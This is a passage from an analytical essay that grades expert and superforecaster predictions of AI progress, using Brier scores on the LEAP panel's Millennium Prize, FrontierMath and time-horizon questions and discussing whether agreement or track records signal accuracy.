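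average of the experts' scores = score of the mean + average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The last term measures the disagreement between experts. It is 0.141 here and can never be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the experts do on average. But the mean can score far worse than one group of experts. Here, the five who expected rapid progress score 0.04, about an eighth of the mean's score.

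The mean forecast can also score better than every panelist's own forecast. One version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three scenarios. If progress turned out moderate, every member of the split panel would score 1.37 on it and the mean would score 1.08, because each camp had put 80% on a single wrong future.

The median forecast can get a worse Brier score than the experts get on average. If three experts answer 10%, 10% and 90% and the event happens, the median scores 0.81, while the experts' scores average 0.54 (lower is better).

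### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. That year Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's experts how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in the autumn of 2026. In September, AI agents at OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, developed with the company's model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day, according to International Business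 Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

If all three LEAP questions resolve as "yes", the experts' Brier scores are:

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 3%, scoring 0.94 | 10%, scoring 0.81 | 30%, scoring 0.49 |
| Median | 10%, scoring 0.81 | 20%, scoring 0.64 | 60%, scoring 0.16 |
| Upper quartile | 20%, scoring 0.64 | 50%, scoring 0.25 | 81%, scoring 0.04 |

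On the 2030 question, an expert at the upper quartile did no better than someone with no opinion. A tenth of the experts answered about 65% or more, which scores 0.12 or better. Most of the panel did badly, but a single miss doesn't prove that a forecast of 20% was unreasonable, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

The panel's published median scored worse than its mean would have. Judging from the published percentiles, the mean for 2030 was roughly 30%, which would score 0.49. If AI had solved nothing by 2030, the median would have scored better than the mean, with 0.04 against 0.09.

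The questions are formally still open. They require credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. Most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably not achievable without AI. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and admits that it far surpassed him in the final stages. That should satisfy most judges. However, International Business Times mentions a rival human proof announced on the same day. If it is correct, a judge could argue that mathematicians didn't need AI for this problem, though the Navier–Stokes result might still settle the question.

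The question is whether a solution has been reported, not whether a prize has been awarded. Many experts with low forecasts thought a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. On their reading, the answer for 2027 would be "no", and an expert who answered 3% would score 0.001 instead of 0.94. Only her written reasons can show whether her 3% meant that AI can't do such mathematics, or that it can but the institute is slow.

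Some of the experts who came closest were partly right for the wrong reason. Many of them relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, but OpenAI solved one instead.

### FrontierMath and time horizons

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. LEAP's question covers Tiers 1 to 3, which range from advanced undergraduate to specialist level, but not Tier 4, a later addition whose problems take experts weeks or months. The results below come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a writer on AI, answered this question as a member of the LEAP panel, so his figures should be for the same tiers.

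| Best score by the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27–38% | 40% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41–70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 94% by September 2026 |

The question asks for the highest score achieved by each date, which cannot fall over time, so the median forecast for 2030 will turn out to be between 19 and 25 points too low. Experts also gave a score that they thought had only a 25% chance of being exceeded by 2030. The median was 93%, and AI passed it more than four years early. The closest forecasts came from the 23% of experts who expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

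Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The best score at the start was 24%, counting OpenAI's new o3 model, whereas LEAP's experts saw a baseline of 19%. That difference may explain part of LEAP's lower forecast. Forecasters in the same survey underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. Their forecast for simple computer tasks was 60%, which Epoch AI called fairly close when it put the result at 66.3%, but it later corrected the result to 72.6%.

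In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the LEAP survey to ask how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. This time horizon is measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

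The public's median was therefore already too low, and the experts' was only 18 minutes above the record, with more than seven months to go. In October, Todd still thought his personal forecast of six hours was on track. If he is right, the median expert will have predicted little more than half the true figure. METR's 27-hour figure from November is for 50% success, so it can't be used to check these forecasts.

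### Which groups came closest

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists, so the two groups can be compared directly. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The table, drawn from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to AI achievements that later occurred. The last row treats each figure as a forecast of a yes-or-no event.

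| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |

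The experts came closer each time, but both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% throughout.

On climate technology, the specialists were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

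Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and ranked the groups in a similar order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A reader would have done well to assume that what the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

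This ranking is less rigorous than the tournament's, because company leaders mostly make loose statements without probabilities, and these can't be given Brier scores. Todd, who did the grading, also took part in the contest, but openly acknowledges personal misses in the review, such as a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

Scoring forecasts early also makes forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress by more than they did. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" in 2026 but can't resolve as "no" until 2030, so the questions already settled include the advances that came surprisingly fast and leave out the milestones that AI will miss. Questions about where AI would stand on a date that has now passed are a fairer test. Forecasters underestimated progress on those too, but by less. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work at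 the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. The 2017 survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had got the pace of progress "just right".

### Could anyone have picked the better forecasters in advance?

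A minister reading LEAP's forecasts in 2025 would have struggled to tell which experts to trust on mathematics, and the experts' jobs would have been little help. Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress. They found significant differences in only 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the comparisons may have missed some real differences.

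Superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and that record didn't make them better at forecasting AI. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about FrontierMath and the Millennium problems, so choosing one group over the other would hardly have changed those forecasts, even though the tournament's results might have suggested trusting AI specialists over superforecasters.

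The experts' written reasons were probably a better guide. Some experts with high FrontierMath forecasts pointed to earlier tests such as MATH, where AI's score had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. Experts with low forecasts often argued that the fastest progress was over. The tournament's results give some support to extrapolating trends. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

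A minister who trusted the extrapolators would still have had to choose which trend to extrapolate. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends. They also misjudged how test scores grow. At a steady rate of progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. An organiser who read the panel's reasons could have caught that mistake and pointed it out between rounds. The disagreement over which trend would continue was reasonable, and reporting both forecasts would have been more useful than trying to choose the right one.

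### Does agreement signal accuracy?

LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts show that experts can largely agree and still be wrong, even though agreement tends to make readers trust a panel more. For the end of 2025, half of the experts forecast between 27% and 38%, and the result was above 38%. They disagreed much more about the Millennium problems, where a sizeable minority came reasonably close.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 40 panels from many fields, with 698 experts and 586 quantities whose true values were known. Agreement between experts did not predict how well a panel performed. On panels that were accurate overall, experts whose ranges caught or missed the true value when their colleagues' ranges did tended to be more accurate. On inaccurate panels, such experts tended to be less accurate. Someone who doesn't yet know whether the consensus is right therefore can't use agreement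 to judge it.

Cooke measures agreement by whether experts' estimates fall on the same side of the true value, or whether their ranges contain or miss it together. Nobody can calculate that until the true value is known. The study is therefore good evidence that shared errors are common, but it doesn't directly test whether forecasts with a narrow interquartile range, which readers can see in advance, are more accurate.

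A small experiment, by contrast, found that forecasts were more likely to be wrong on questions with a wider spread of answers, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053). In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi in which 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, played experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had been settled after the model's training data ended. They saw a summary of each other's answers between rounds, and stopped when the standard deviation fell below 10 points or after five rounds.

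Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so the spread in their answers may reflect the model's lack of information about a question rather than real disagreement. Spread and error may also rise together simply because both depend on the average forecast. Answers that average 97% can't differ much, and the forecast is usually right, while answers that average 50% can differ widely, and the forecast is wrong about half the time. A fairer test would compare questions with the same average but different spreads, which for AI panels would take many more settled questions than anyone has yet.

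Even before the outcome is known, disagreement can show that some forecasts are inaccurate. The split panel's two camps can't both be close to the truth, so by the formula at the start of this section, the panel's scores for rapid progress must average at least 0.141 whatever happens. The same reasoning can expose overconfidence. Carlini asked readers of a personal website to forecast AI progress by giving ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests in 2027, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer could fall within more than half of them. This check doesn't work when experts agree, because they can all be wrong together.

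Cooke also found that averaging the experts' median estimates of a quantity was barely better than picking an expert at random. Suppose the true value is 15 and three experts estimate 10, 20 and 10,000. Their average is 3,343, so its error is about 222 times the true value, and so is the average error of an expert picked at random. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the median of the result gives a value close to 20, provided each expert's distribution is fairly narrow. In an earlier set of 49 studies, the average error was 1,472 times the true value for averaged medians, 3.8 times for the median of the combined distributions, and 2.2 times when experts who did better when tested had more influence.

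A few enormous misses produce most of that gap. The result matters for quantities without an upper limit, such as revenue, but it isn't a reason to avoid averaging scenario weights, which always lie between 0 and 100% and so can't produce such misses. It also doesn't count against LEAP's usual practice of taking the median of the experts' medians, because one extreme answer has little effect on a median. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters.

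### Why the scenario weights have to wait

Nobody can grade LEAP's forecasts about slow, moderate and rapid progress until December 2030, when its panel will vote on which scenario came true. Some forecasts of the record score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, can be checked sooner, because the record can't fall and any forecast below it is already wrong. But fast progress in mathematics doesn't determine which scenario the panel will choose, because the panel has to weigh software, science, creative writing, driving and housework together.

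Even in 2030, the vote will provide only one result. If progress is rapid, a minister who had trusted the split panel's two camps equally should trust them in proportion to the probabilities they gave rapid progress, 80% and 5%. By Bayes' rule, 94% of her trust then goes to the five panelists who expected it. That is a strong reason to prefer their next forecast of AI capabilities, unless their success was due to a single lucky assumption.

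When forecast events are linked, several successes can be little more evidence than one. Suppose one camp had given each of four mathematical milestones a 60% chance, another had given each 20%, and AI reached all four. If the milestones were independent, the evidence would favour the first camp by 81 to 1. If they were bound to happen together or not at all, it would favour that camp by only 3 to 1. The real milestones are closely linked. OpenAI says its agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and that it then gave the solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Both results also built on human work. Quanta Magazine traces the change in mathematicians' expectations to a 2013 result on the Euler equations by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo. Counting LEAP's Millennium questions for 2027, 2030 and 2040 as three successes would overstate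 the evidence even more, because the same proof could settle all of them.

Being right about what AI can do is also different from being right about its effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly correct, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that large effects on output and employment haven't appeared, which is what most forecasters expected. The same people often made capability forecasts that looked too cautious and economic forecasts that looked about right.

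The tournament showed a similar gap between short-run and long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and both below 0.01 if he doesn't, in which case the result will provide almost no evidence about which group understood AI better.
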